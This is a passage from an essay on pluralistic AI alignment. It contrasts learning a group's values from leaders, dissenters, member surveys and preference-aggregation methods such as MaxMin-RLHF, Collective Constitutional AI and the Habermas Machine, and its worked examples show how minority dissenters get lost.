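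W. E. B. Du Bois had congratulated Washington on the Atlanta speech, but in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) he wrote that Washington was asking Black people to give up political power, civil rights and higher education, at least for the time being, and that they had been losing all three since the speech. He also objected to how Washington had become their leader. Du Bois saw some gain when a group gets a leader through "outer pressure", but said the group loses the education it would get from finding and criticising its own leaders. He warned that hushing honest opponents drives some of the best into silence and leads others to speak so intemperately that nobody listens. Even so, he called Washington the one recognised spokesman of ten million people.

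It later emerged that Washington had been secretly paying for lawsuits against the Alabama rules that stopped Black men from voting. White listeners who took his public remarks as the settled opinion of Black Southerners did not even know all of Washington's own views. He had genuine Black supporters, and many Black listeners in Atlanta were in tears by the end of the speech. But a Black man in the South could be lynched for much less than demanding equality, so nobody could have known how many of them agreed with the bargain and how many merely thought it prudent.

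### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. The Martinez children grew up on the reservation and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote there or inherit their mother's home. After failing to persuade the tribe to change the rule, Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribal governments to give people equal protection.

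In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that Congress had not authorised members to bring such suits against a tribe in federal court. Martinez still had a right to equal protection under the Act, but only the tribal authorities could grant it, and they had already refused.

The case shows how leaders can define a tradition, though it has little to do with preference falsification, because Martinez's disagreement was clear. The Pueblo defended the ordinance as an expression of its patriarchal culture, although before 1939 it had dealt with mixed marriages case by case. On the other hand, deciding who belongs is among the most basic powers of a self-governing people, and federal officials had a long record of using their own definitions of who was Indian to take land. Those who prefer reform from within can point to the Pueblo members'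 2012 vote to change the rule, though it came 34 years after the judgment.

### Shah Bano

Shah Bano, a Muslim woman in Indore, had been married for more than 40 years when she sued her husband for support under a section of India's criminal code that protects destitute relatives. She said he had put her out of their house. He divorced her and argued that Muslim law obliged him to support her for only three months. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that the criminal code overrode Muslim personal law, offered its own reading of the Koran, and urged the state to adopt a single civil code for Indians of every religion.

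Jeff Spinner-Halev describes the aftermath in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* (2001). Muslims held large demonstrations across the country. Some Muslims, including several women's organisations, backed the judgment but were less vocal, and the few Muslim politicians who favoured it soon lost power. Late that year Shah Bano put her thumbprint to an open letter rejecting the judgment she had won. According to the letter, religious leaders had explained to her that the judgment went against Islamic law. An outsider reading the letter could not tell whether she had been persuaded or worn down by months of pressure.

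Parliament then passed the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act 1986 to undo the judgment. Under the Act, a divorced woman who could not support herself after about three months was to seek help from her relatives, or from a Muslim charitable board if they could not provide it. A couple could choose the secular rules instead, but Spinner-Halev reports that few did, and suggests that other Muslims might have seen that choice as treachery. The courts have since undone much of the Act's effect. In 2001 the Supreme Court interpreted the Act as requiring a husband to make fair provision for his ex-wife's future within those three months, and in 2024 it confirmed that divorced Muslim women can still claim maintenance under the criminal code.

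Clerics were only partly responsible for the anger of 1985. Hindu nationalists were demanding a mosque, the Babri Masjid, for a temple, and also wanted to abolish Muslim family law. Many Muslims who had nothing against Shah Bano could reasonably fear what might follow her victory.

### The reply from oppressed groups' history

Spinner-Halev builds his answer to the critics on that fear. He accepts that the family laws of Muslims in India and Israel discriminate against women, but asks who has the standing to change them. A state that has mistreated a group for generations can't expect its members to believe that it will now protect them from each other. Giving the group a vote doesn't solve this, since the majority can outvote them on their own affairs.

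He adds that imposed reform tends to fail. Governments that tried to improve indigenous peoples took children from their parents and banned their languages, with disastrous results. By contrast, Egypt's mostly Muslim legislature made it easier for women to leave a marriage in 2000, with the support of some clergy and, by his account, little protest. He expects that Israeli Muslims would fiercely resist a similar change by Israel's mostly Jewish parliament, because so much else in their lives is already under Jewish control.

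This defence has limits. Spinner-Halev thinks outsiders may step in when a group denies its members physical safety or the means to live, and he does not want to leave family law to the clergy. The Indian and Israeli states already influence which interpretation of Islamic law prevails, India by interpreting it in state courts and Israel by appointing the judges. He wants both states to hand the task of interpretation to representatives accountable to the whole community, "not a few male religious elites". His view of who should speak for Muslims is surprisingly close to Okin's.

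Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist who answered Okin in Boston Review, agrees with her that forced marriage and the suppression of women are wrong on any moral view, but he thinks she reasons from extreme cases. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. French feminists who saw only submission missed these reasons. Parekh grants that people are often brainwashed, but he finds it patronising to assume this of every woman who rejects feminism. He thinks outsiders should neither accept such women's accounts of themselves uncritically nor overrule them.

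His other point should trouble the critics more. A community that outsiders constantly harass and ridicule is likely to panic and close ranks, which makes life harder for its reformers. Okin did not help her case by writing that some women might be better off if the culture they were born into gradually became extinct. She offered the alternative that it might change to support their equality, but a leader could easily quote the remark about extinction to portray local feminists as agents of a hostile majority.

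### Dissenters whom outsiders like

If leaders are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask dissenters. But somebody has to choose which ones.

In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Homi Bhabha writes that Okin's wish to give a seat to younger women who are not "co-opted" smacks a little of "divide and rule". An outsider who decides which members have been co-opted can end up hearing only from those who share the outsider's views.

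The legal scholar David Schraub has studied this problem in what he calls "dissident minorities", members of a marginalised group who reject its consensus on something the group considers vital to its survival or equal standing. Unlike Green's internal minorities, they stand apart because of their opinions, whatever their sex or sexuality. Disagreement on other subjects doesn't count. Other Jews sometimes call a Jewish anti-Zionist a traitor, but they don't usually say this of a Jewish opponent of abortion, even though about 83% of American Jews think abortion should be legal in most or all cases.

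Dissidents of this kind suffer abuse from their own side, but they can also gain influence far beyond their numbers because they tell a more powerful audience what it wants to hear. Derrick Bell observed that white Americans often discounted Black testimony about racism but gave "enhanced standing" to Black people who criticised other Black people. At a US House committee hearing on white nationalism in 2019, the Republicans' witness was Candace Owens, a Black conservative, who said that white nationalism was not among the 100 biggest problems facing Black Americans.

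Schraub defends the right of dissidents to say such things in public. He objects when they offer themselves, or let others use them, as a substitute for listening to the rest of the group. In 1942 the federal Bureau of Engraving and Printing was considering whether to end segregated seating in its cafeteria. Most of its Black employees wanted to end it, but managers picked older workers who favoured segregation to represent Black staff at the meetings. Those workers still reported what the majority wanted, and the Bureau eventually desegregated.

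Those workers could act as they did because they knew what their colleagues thought, which an outsider often doesn't know. Schraub sets aside how an issue becomes a matter of consensus, but admits that a supposed consensus may reflect the interests of a group's more powerful members. If Kuran is right, the consensus may also be partly an illusion. An outsider who dismisses a dissident as unrepresentative could be dismissing the first of the ten people in the congregation.

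### What survives of the argument

Much of Spinner-Halev's reply concerns coercion. An AI developer that doubts a council's account of its people's values has not changed their law or taken anyone's children, so the history he describes does not oblige the developer to believe the council. He would have a stronger objection if the developer trained its model to tell Muslim users that a reformist reading of divorce law was the correct one. The developer would then be using its reach to settle an argument among Muslims, as it would if it trained the model to give only the clerics' reading.

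The critics' account of how recognition creates power fits Washington's career very well, but it fits the other two cases less neatly. Martinez's opponents already governed the Pueblo and didn't need an outsider to make them important, and many of the Muslims who marched in 1985 probably meant what they said. So when a group has a powerful leader, its members' public agreement is weak evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't follow that most of them secretly disagree. How weak the evidence is depends on what happens to members who object. A developer can often find this out by asking whether critics have lost jobs or been expelled, and whether any of them would talk in confidence.

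A leader's statements are still good evidence of a group's official position, which is sometimes all a developer needs. But it is a mistake for the developer to present that position as what the members value. To correct that mistake, the developer would need to know roughly how many members disagree, and neither the leader nor the dissenter is well placed to say.

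## The case for learning a group's values from its members' data

On the third view, the developer collects answers from many members and fits a model to them, so nobody has to speak for the group. Much of the appeal is that members can disagree without having to be brave. In the kind of congregation Kuran describes, a secret ballot would have shown at once that there were ten dissenters.

A leader has little reason to mention that 30% of the members reject the official position, but a survey would show it. A survey also counts every respondent equally, including those an AI developer would never invite to a meeting. Members can answer in private, though some will doubt that their answers will stay private. A developer can also test a statistical model of the members' views by holding back some of their answers and counting how many the model predicts correctly, which it can't do with a leader's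 word.

After collecting the answers, the developer has to turn them into something a model can act on. The main methods do this differently, and some leave out the dissenters' views.

### Altman's weighted average

The popular form of this view comes from Sam Altman, who spoke of a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Carlson had asked where ChatGPT's moral framework came from. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman had said moments earlier that he wanted the collective moral view of ChatGPT's users, but added "I don't want to say average". He named two populations, the users for now and eventually humanity, and did not explain how he would weight people's views.

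The result depends heavily on the weights. Counting each conversation once, instead of each person once, gives more weight to countries where people use ChatGPT a lot. Some moral views also have no sensible average. If one person thinks divorce is a sin and another thinks it is a right, a position halfway between them may satisfy neither. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model maximising average preference may suit "no one in particular".

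Carlson raised a similar problem when he asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as much as most Africans do. Altman replied that individual users should be free to hold that view without the AI telling them they are immoral. This is reasonable, but it abandons averaging, because a model doesn't need the average view to leave each user's considered beliefs alone.

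Altman also did not claim that OpenAI computes this weighted average, only that he hopes its decisions will resemble it. He said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and people who think about the ethics of technology before writing its Model Spec, and that Carlson should hold him accountable for the result. Fortune (2025) also reported that he and the board make the final decision.

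### Predicting how a group would answer

Researchers have developed more exact versions of the idea. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, dealt with groups about which a developer has only a little data. They began with surveys that had put the same multiple-choice questions to many groups. For each group g and each question q with T options, they recorded the share of respondents who chose each option:

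P_g(q) = (y₁, y₂, …, y_T), where the shares add up to 1.

They then trained a separate model to work alongside the language model. In each round of training, this model received some of one group's shares and predicted the rest. After training on many groups, it could predict a new group's answers from a handful of known ones, much as someone who hears a stranger's opinions on taxes and policing can guess their opinion on gun control.

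Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 demographic groups in the United States and on 14 countries, giving it 15 or 20 known examples from each. They scored it by how closely its predicted shares matched the real ones. On average, it beat the next-best method by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. One of the two language models they used, a chat-tuned version of Llama 2, matched the groups less closely than a rule that gave every option an equal share. Both language models are long out of date, but the method can work with others.

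Each of the fifteen examples, though, records how all of a group's respondents divided on a question, so somebody must already have surveyed the group. With this method, the developer doesn't have to ask thousands of questions, but still needs answers from a decent sample of members. Zhao and colleagues add that survey samples may not represent a whole group, and that all their data were in English, which many people in those 14 countries do not speak at home.

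If 20% of a group reject the majority's answer, an accurate prediction includes that 20%, but their views can still be lost when a developer uses the prediction. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the predicted scores as a reward for tuning a language model, or to choose the best of several candidate answers. Suppose the scores for three answers are 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that samples answers in those proportions gives one of the less popular answers 30% of the time, while one that always chooses the highest score gives the majority's answer every time, as it would if the group were unanimous.

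Even the model that samples shows its spread of answers only across many conversations, while each user sees just one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a system can match a population's range of views overall and still back down whenever a particular user objects. A user who belongs to the majority might then never hear that some members disagree.

### A small model for each community

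A developer can also build a separate model for each community. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained copies of a small language model on six collections of text, taken from news outlets and social media on the left, in the centre and on the right. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment, and a larger model reads the comments before it replies. It can summarise all of them, or choose the one that best fits a perspective the user has requested. To imitate a whole population, it answers once after reading each comment, and the system combines the results:

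d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k.

Here d₁ is the spread of answers the larger model produces when given the first community's comment, and w₁ is that community's weight, such as the proportion of registered voters who are Democrats. The weights add up to 1.

This method makes a small model the community's spokesperson, a role that statistics were supposed to replace. The developer treats the model's comments as the community's view, although the community didn't choose the model and may not know it exists. The model has some advantages over a human spokesperson. It learned from many people's writing, it has no position to protect, and a developer can add another without retraining the larger model. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about Asian cultures, the system's answers moved 5.2% closer to survey results from countries such as Japan and India. A model for African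 cultures brought a 6.7% improvement for countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, but that one model represented a continent of more than fifty countries.

A dissenter's opinion can be lost at two points. Each community model writes a single comment, so a minority opinion has no effect unless that comment includes it. The larger model may then leave the comment out of its reply. On average, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected anywhere in the final reply, and about a third of the reply's sentences matched no community's comment. Weighting the communities doesn't solve this, because the weights depend on a community's size and not on how divided it is, so a community that splits 55 to 45 can be counted as if it had one opinion.

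Developers also decide who counts as a member when they choose the training text. A model trained on conservative newspapers has learned mostly from journalists, whom conservatives did not elect. Social media text comes from more people, but only from those who post. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that suitable text may be hard to collect for many communities, and that hateful fringe groups might want a model of their own. A developer who refuses them one is again using their own judgement about whose values deserve to be represented.

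### Raising the worst-off group

An average over a whole population represents small, unusual groups poorly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when developers fit one reward model to everyone, it must fall short of what a group wants by at least a certain amount. That minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

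They also showed this in an experiment with two groups of simulated users. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Their remedy is to fit a reward model to each group and tune the language model for whichever group is currently doing worst. It looks for the language model π that maximises

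(the minimum over groups u of F_u(π)) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to π's answers. The other term is a penalty of strength β for moving far from the starting model, π₀. If the developer does not know who belongs to which group, an algorithm sorts people by their choices. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts what they chose, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats.

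Under this rule, the tuned model's answers beat the starting model's in 60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, up from 45.1% after tuning with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data. By the majority's standards, the figure rose from 55.1% to 57.5%. However, the comparisons covered only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged them. GPT-4 had also played the users by following a prompt that described each group's preferences, so there was hardly any disagreement within each group to test the method on.

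Members of real groups often disagree, and the formula Chakraborty and colleagues use hides this. They borrow their rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice and describe it as maximising the minimum utility of all individuals, but their formula takes the minimum over groups. Within each group, it still averages across members, because it treats the group's preference for one answer over another as the share of members who prefer it.

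A small example shows what can go wrong. A model has to give 100 people either answer x or answer y, and each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1.

| Members | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: all 80 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group B: 14 who prefer x | 1 | 0 |
| Group B: 6 dissenters | 0 | 1 |
| *Average for group A* | *0.5* | *1* |
| *Average for group B* | *0.7* | *0.3* |

An ordinary average over all 100 people favors y, by 0.86 to 0.54. The 14 people in group B who prefer x then get nothing, which is the kind of result the rule is meant to prevent. The rule compares the lower group average under each answer, 0.5 for x and 0.3 for y, and picks x. This raises group B's average from 0.3 to 0.7, but the six members who prefer y fall from 1 to 0, the largest loss possible in the example. Because the rule uses only group averages, it counts the change only as a gain for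 their group.

Applying Sen's rule to individuals doesn't favor any single answer, because every answer leaves somebody with 0. If the model can vary its answers, the best mixture under the rule gives x half the time, which guarantees everyone an average of at least 0.5. When the rule is applied to groups instead, the best mixture (ignoring the penalty) gives x about 78% of the time. Both groups then average about 0.61, but the dissenters average only 0.22.

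Sorting people by their choices wouldn't help the dissenters either. Since they prefer y, the algorithm would probably put them with group A, whose members also prefer it. That group of 86 would value x at about 0.47 on average and y at 1, while the remaining 14 would value x at 1 and y at 0. The rule would still pick x. The six would now be in a group that shares their preference, but its average wouldn't show that they hate x while the other 80 just like it less than y.

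*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a later paper, makes this loss easier to see. It measures the gap between what a group's members would get on average if each received their own favourite answer and the best that any single policy could achieve for the group. It splits this gap into the loss from staying near the starting model and a part it labels "disagreement within the group". In the example, everyone's favourite is worth 1 to them. Group A loses nothing to internal disagreement, because y suits all its members. Group B loses 0.3, because even a model serving only group B could raise the group's average to just 0.7.

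The paper's strongest guarantee is for groups with a small total difference. Each of them gets close to the best possible result, even if other groups are badly divided. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker for a divided group like B. Groups may overlap, so a developer could protect the six dissenters by listing them as a separate group, but only if it knew they existed.

### Do the members of a group agree?

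The case for fitting a model to a group is much stronger if its members mostly agree. Lin and Wei (2026) assume that they do in *CommunityBench*. They recommend "community-level alignment" as a middle ground between giving everyone the same model, which neglects minorities, and building one for each person, which costs too much and needs more data than most people supply. They argue that people already sort themselves into communities, and that a community's members have highly consistent values.

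Their benchmark, released in January 2026, contains 12,149 items from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a site where people post in forums on particular subjects and vote each other's contributions up or down. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community from its 50 most upvoted posts. One version of the prompt required exactly three bullet points of at most 15 words each, covering who the members believe they are, what they value, and how warm and competent they seem. GPT-4o also described the style and stance of the top 20 comments in each discussion.

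An item usually consists of a profile, a post and about four real comments on it. Lin and Wei set four tasks. A model had to pick the comment the community liked best, predict how the community's approval was divided among the comments, identify the community from how approval was divided, and write a reply in the community's style.

Reddit doesn't publish separate counts of upvotes and downvotes on comments, so Lin and Wei had to estimate them to measure approval. A comment with a net score of 40 might have 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 400 and 360. They based their estimates on the proportion of upvotes on the original post, smoothed them, and calculated each option's share of the upvotes. These shares don't show how many people disliked a comment. They also aren't shares of members, because one person can upvote several comments and most people vote on none.

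Lin and Wei tested 17 models, none of them current. The table gives five of them.

| Model | Picks the favourite comment | Error in predicted shares (lower is better) | Agreement on the order (1 is perfect) | Identifies the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.136 | 0.15 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.131 | 0.14 | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.114 | 0.17 | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.113 | 0.01 | 29.2% |
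| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.246 | 0.04 | 47.4% |

Guessing among four comments would be right about 25% of the time, so even the best model had learned rather little from the profile about what the community liked. Larger models generally did better, but less consistently than Lin and Wei claim. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 38.1%, while the 32-billion-parameter one scored 37%. All the models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers.

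The high scores for identifying communities are misleading. When Lin and Wei withheld the information about how approval had divided, GPT-4o still achieved 92% of its usual accuracy. It could mostly rely on subject matter, since a knitting forum is easy to tell from a motorcycle forum without knowing what their members value. On the writing task, DeepSeek-R1 came first by a wide margin. Three models judged that task by majority vote. One of them, GPT-4o, was also a competitor, but the judges' verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

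The benchmark also has a figure that bears on whether members agree. For each item, Lin and Wei calculated the entropy of the community's preferences, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the options' shares. Entropy is 0 if one comment gets all the approval, and it is highest if every comment gets the same amount. The mean was 1.54. Lin and Wei don't give the unit, but it must be bits, which use logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms, four options could produce at most 1.39. In bits the maximum is 2, so the mean is 77% of the highest possible value.

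One way to get 1.54 bits is for four comments to receive 60%, 22%, 11% and 7% of the approval. That community has a clear favourite, but two fifths of its approval goes to other comments, so its agreement is hard to call high. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest limited agreement. It had the lowest error in predicting the comments' shares but almost no ability to predict their order. A model would get this result if it predicted nearly even shares, but its error would be low only if many of the real shares were fairly even too.

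However, Lin and Wei looked for comments that differed in content, sentiment and popularity, and threw out sets without enough variety. This probably made the communities look more divided than they are, because it excluded items on which everyone said much the same thing. Their smoothing also evens out the shares, though requiring comments of differing popularity makes them less even. The figure therefore can't show how much the members of a typical community disagree, but it does mean that the benchmark gives no support to its own underlying assumption.

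A more serious problem is that the profiles probably leave out dissenters' views. Reddit users often vote down opinions they dislike, so a member who rejects the majority's view is unlikely to have written one of the 50 most upvoted posts used to build a profile. Those posts show what was popular, and on most forums anyone with an account can vote, whether or not they take part in the community. In the favourite-comment task, a model that picks the comment dissenters liked is marked wrong. When Lin and Wei replaced the short profiles with the raw conversations, the models did better, which suggests that the profiles had left out something useful about the members.

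Lin and Wei have evidence that data about communities can help. A small model trained on their Reddit data predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than the same model did when they only told it each person's demographic details. But its predictions were more accurate when they used a profile combining all of someone's group identities than when they used any single identity, and the two sets of predictions matched less than half the time. If predictions based on religion or social status alone differ so often from those based on the full profile, the members of any one such group probably agree less than Lin and Wei assume.

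### Too few members to count

Statistics work best for large groups that pollsters already survey. If a religious minority makes up 1% of the population, a national survey of 2,000 people will include about 20 of its members. If half of them say yes to a question, the true figure for the group could easily be anywhere between 28% and 72%. A developer that wanted to know what the women under 30 in that minority think might have answers from only two or three people.

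Wu and Bodhwani describe a trade-off in how broadly to define a group. A broad group hides the differences between its members, while a narrow one gives the developer too few answers, and the developer may fill the gap with assumptions. Of the 70 works they surveyed, only 29 met their requirement of specifying both a kind of pluralism and a real population to check the model against. Many of the others dealt with communities, personas or values. Wu and Bodhwani don't dismiss that work, but a claim to represent a group is hard to assess if nobody has compared the model with the group's members.

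Dissenting views can also drop out of the data before any method is applied to it. Bao and colleagues note that developers often filter out examples on which annotators disagree. A reward model trained on the remaining examples would show more agreement than the annotators had, and no later step could recover the missing disagreement.

A developer with a limited budget for questions has to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) derives an ideal allocation of questions for groups that don't overlap. The developer first asks each group just enough to raise its average utility to a set minimum, then spends the rest of the budget where the remaining losses are largest. This protects small groups that a plain average would neglect. But the minimum applies to a group's average, as in the example with x and y, so a group can reach it while its dissenters get nothing.

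If a group is too small to survey, a developer may still have to rely on a few individuals who know the community, but there is much less excuse for doing this with a group as large as American Catholics or Indian Muslims. A decent private survey would show roughly how many members reject the official position, and the developer could take that figure into account instead of treating the group as having a single view.

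## The case for keeping members distinct instead of giving the group one voice

A developer who learns that 30% of a group's members reject its official position still has to decide what to do about them. The group's leader would probably leave them out, and a model that always gives the group's most popular answer also leaves them out. The fourth view is that the developer should keep the members distinct, so that anyone who looks at the result can see where they differ.

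Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies contain disagreements nobody can argue away, and hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts. They reject the view that these disagreements come down to misunderstanding and that patient discussion would uncover an aim everyone shares. Much the same seems true of a parish, whose members can disagree about contraception for decades while sharing a building and a budget. A single statement of the parish's values may then describe a view that few parishioners hold, and it hides what they argue about.

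Researchers have tried several ways of keeping members distinct, and some preserve much more of the disagreement than others.

### Polis and the public constitution

Polis is an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, used it to ask Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They planned to train a model on the answers with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grading model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a written principle. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers liked this method because the public can understand written principles and help write them.

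*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add a statement once they had voted on 30. The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

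Polis sorted the participants by how they had voted. It turned each person's votes into a point on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike landed close together, and divided the points into clusters. Nobody had to say which group they belonged to. This time there were two clusters, and the score for a statement s was

score(s) = P(agree | cluster A) × P(agree | cluster B),

where each P is the estimated share of that cluster that agrees with s. If there are more clusters, the formula multiplies more shares.

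Suppose that 90% of cluster A and 20% of cluster B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A second statement, supported by 60% of each cluster, scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A plain vote would have ranked the first statement higher. Cluster A had 708 people and cluster B had 386 (before the organisers removed invalid entries), so about 65% of all participants would have backed the first statement and 60% the second. The formula doesn't weight clusters by size, so a small cluster that dislikes a statement can give it a low score.

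The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic was then using. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each cluster, or about 85% of each if both supported it equally. The test was much stricter than a majority vote and gave each cluster close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone.

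A veto can only exclude principles. One proposed statement was that AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The clusters of participants disagreed about both, so the organisers left both out, and the 75 principles in the final constitution don't show that disagreement. Some of the principles they did include, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", are so agreeable that it is hard to see how a model would act on them.

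Polis also does little for dissenters who are scattered across clusters. If 10% of each of two clusters reject a statement, it still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. A Catholic who votes with the rest of her parish on everything except the ordination of women will be grouped with them, and her objection will barely lower the score. The method mainly protects people who disagree with the others on many issues.

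Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which the public had helped to write. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two did about equally well on language and maths. But the public model's answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality.

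The participants had no power over what Anthropic did next. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that in its later models the company adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

### Several statements instead of one

A developer can also look for several statements that each suit some of the people, instead of one list that everybody accepts. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this with a language model, which writes new statements and predicts how highly each participant would rate them, based on what that person has written.

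Suppose that 100 people are to share five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 of them. The procedure is:

1. Find a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, judging it by whichever of the 20 likes it least.
2. Add it to the list, and set aside the 20 people who like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, and so on until there are five statements.

With n people and k statements, if a bloc of at least n/k people would all rate some statement at or above a certain level, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate at or above that level.

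This guarantee is weaker than it seems. In a bloc of exactly 20, only one member has to get a statement that good, and the other 19 may get something worse. In a bloc of 30, at least 11 must get one, because 20 disappointed members would form a bloc of their own. A bloc of 10 has no guarantee, even if its members agree completely. The developer could lower the threshold to 10 people by asking for ten statements, but the result would be twice as long and a bloc of five would still have no guarantee.

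*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, does more for small blocs. It gives each statement a cost and the whole list a budget, and a statement with a higher cost must represent more people. For example, if the cost is length and the budget is 200 words, 10 people out of 100 are entitled to a 20-word statement. The original proof assumed a language model that makes no mistakes, and the follow-up also proves a weaker guarantee for models that do.

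A later version of the original paper includes a trial on abortion from August 2024. A sample of 100 Americans described their views at length, and the procedure used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one combined discomfort with abortion with support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated each statement from 0 to 6 for how well it captured their own view, and Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

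People gave the statement meant for them an average rating of 5.31, and 84 of the 100 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Having five statements partly explains this, since 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings even when the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five statements that represented the first sample. People's average rating across all ten statements, including those meant for someone else, was only 2.74.

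Fish and colleagues also looked for people whom their list represented poorly. The largest bloc they found had five members, who gave the top rating to a statement on GPT-4o's list that abortion should be criminalised in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement they had received. Five is well short of 20, so they had no complaint under the rule. That may be fair enough in a summary of American opinion, but these five people hold one of the most distinctive views in the sample, and this approach was supposed to keep such dissenters visible. The researchers could compare their list only with the five statements on GPT-4o's, so they may have missed a larger bloc.

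### The Habermas Machine

When a group needs a joint statement, its members may want a chance to object before anyone publishes it in their name. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a language model for this and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action inspired it. They reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, Science, 2024).

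Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. The machine drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and a voting rule chooses one from the members' rankings of them. The members then write critiques of that statement, and the machine revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine over several rounds of data collection to maximize the group's approval.

They tested it on 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, using topics that included Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with one another.

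According to the abstract, quoted in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the machine "prominently incorporated dissenting voices" instead of simply appealing to the majority. That is encouraging, but its voting rule, the Schulze method, limits what dissenters can achieve. The method compares the drafts two at a time, so if three people in a group of five rank the same draft first, it wins every comparison, whatever the other two think. The two dissenters therefore depend on the machine to write a statement that meets their objection and still pleases the other three. On a question such as whether women may preach, there may be no such statement, in which case the machine can only be vague or take a side.

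Leibo and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, are suspicious of the whole aim. They cite Tessler's paper as an example of the belief that disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. The fall in division doesn't settle whether they are right, because people may have learned something from the statement or may have given in to a well-written text. The fall is also a problem for a developer who wants to know what members already think, since the procedure changes their opinions while collecting them.

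It would help to keep the original opinions and the last round of objections next to the final statement, much as courts do when they publish dissenting judgments. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) lists "aggregation without dissent records" among the signs that a system has treated a contested matter as settled.

### A model for each member

Personal alignment fits a model to one person at a time. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each person i their own score, r_i, instead of one score for everybody. The developer estimates r_i from a person's choices or written opinions and steers the model towards answers that score well for that person. If 60 members of a group prefer A and 40 prefer B, each member gets the answer they prefer, and nobody has to decide what the group thinks. Peter and Devlin complain that most projects to widen public input merge the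 participants' views into one set of principles. They make an exception for PRISM, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, which developers could use for personal alignment.

An AI delegate acts for one member when the group makes a decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues trained digital representatives of this kind. However, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models perform such tasks.

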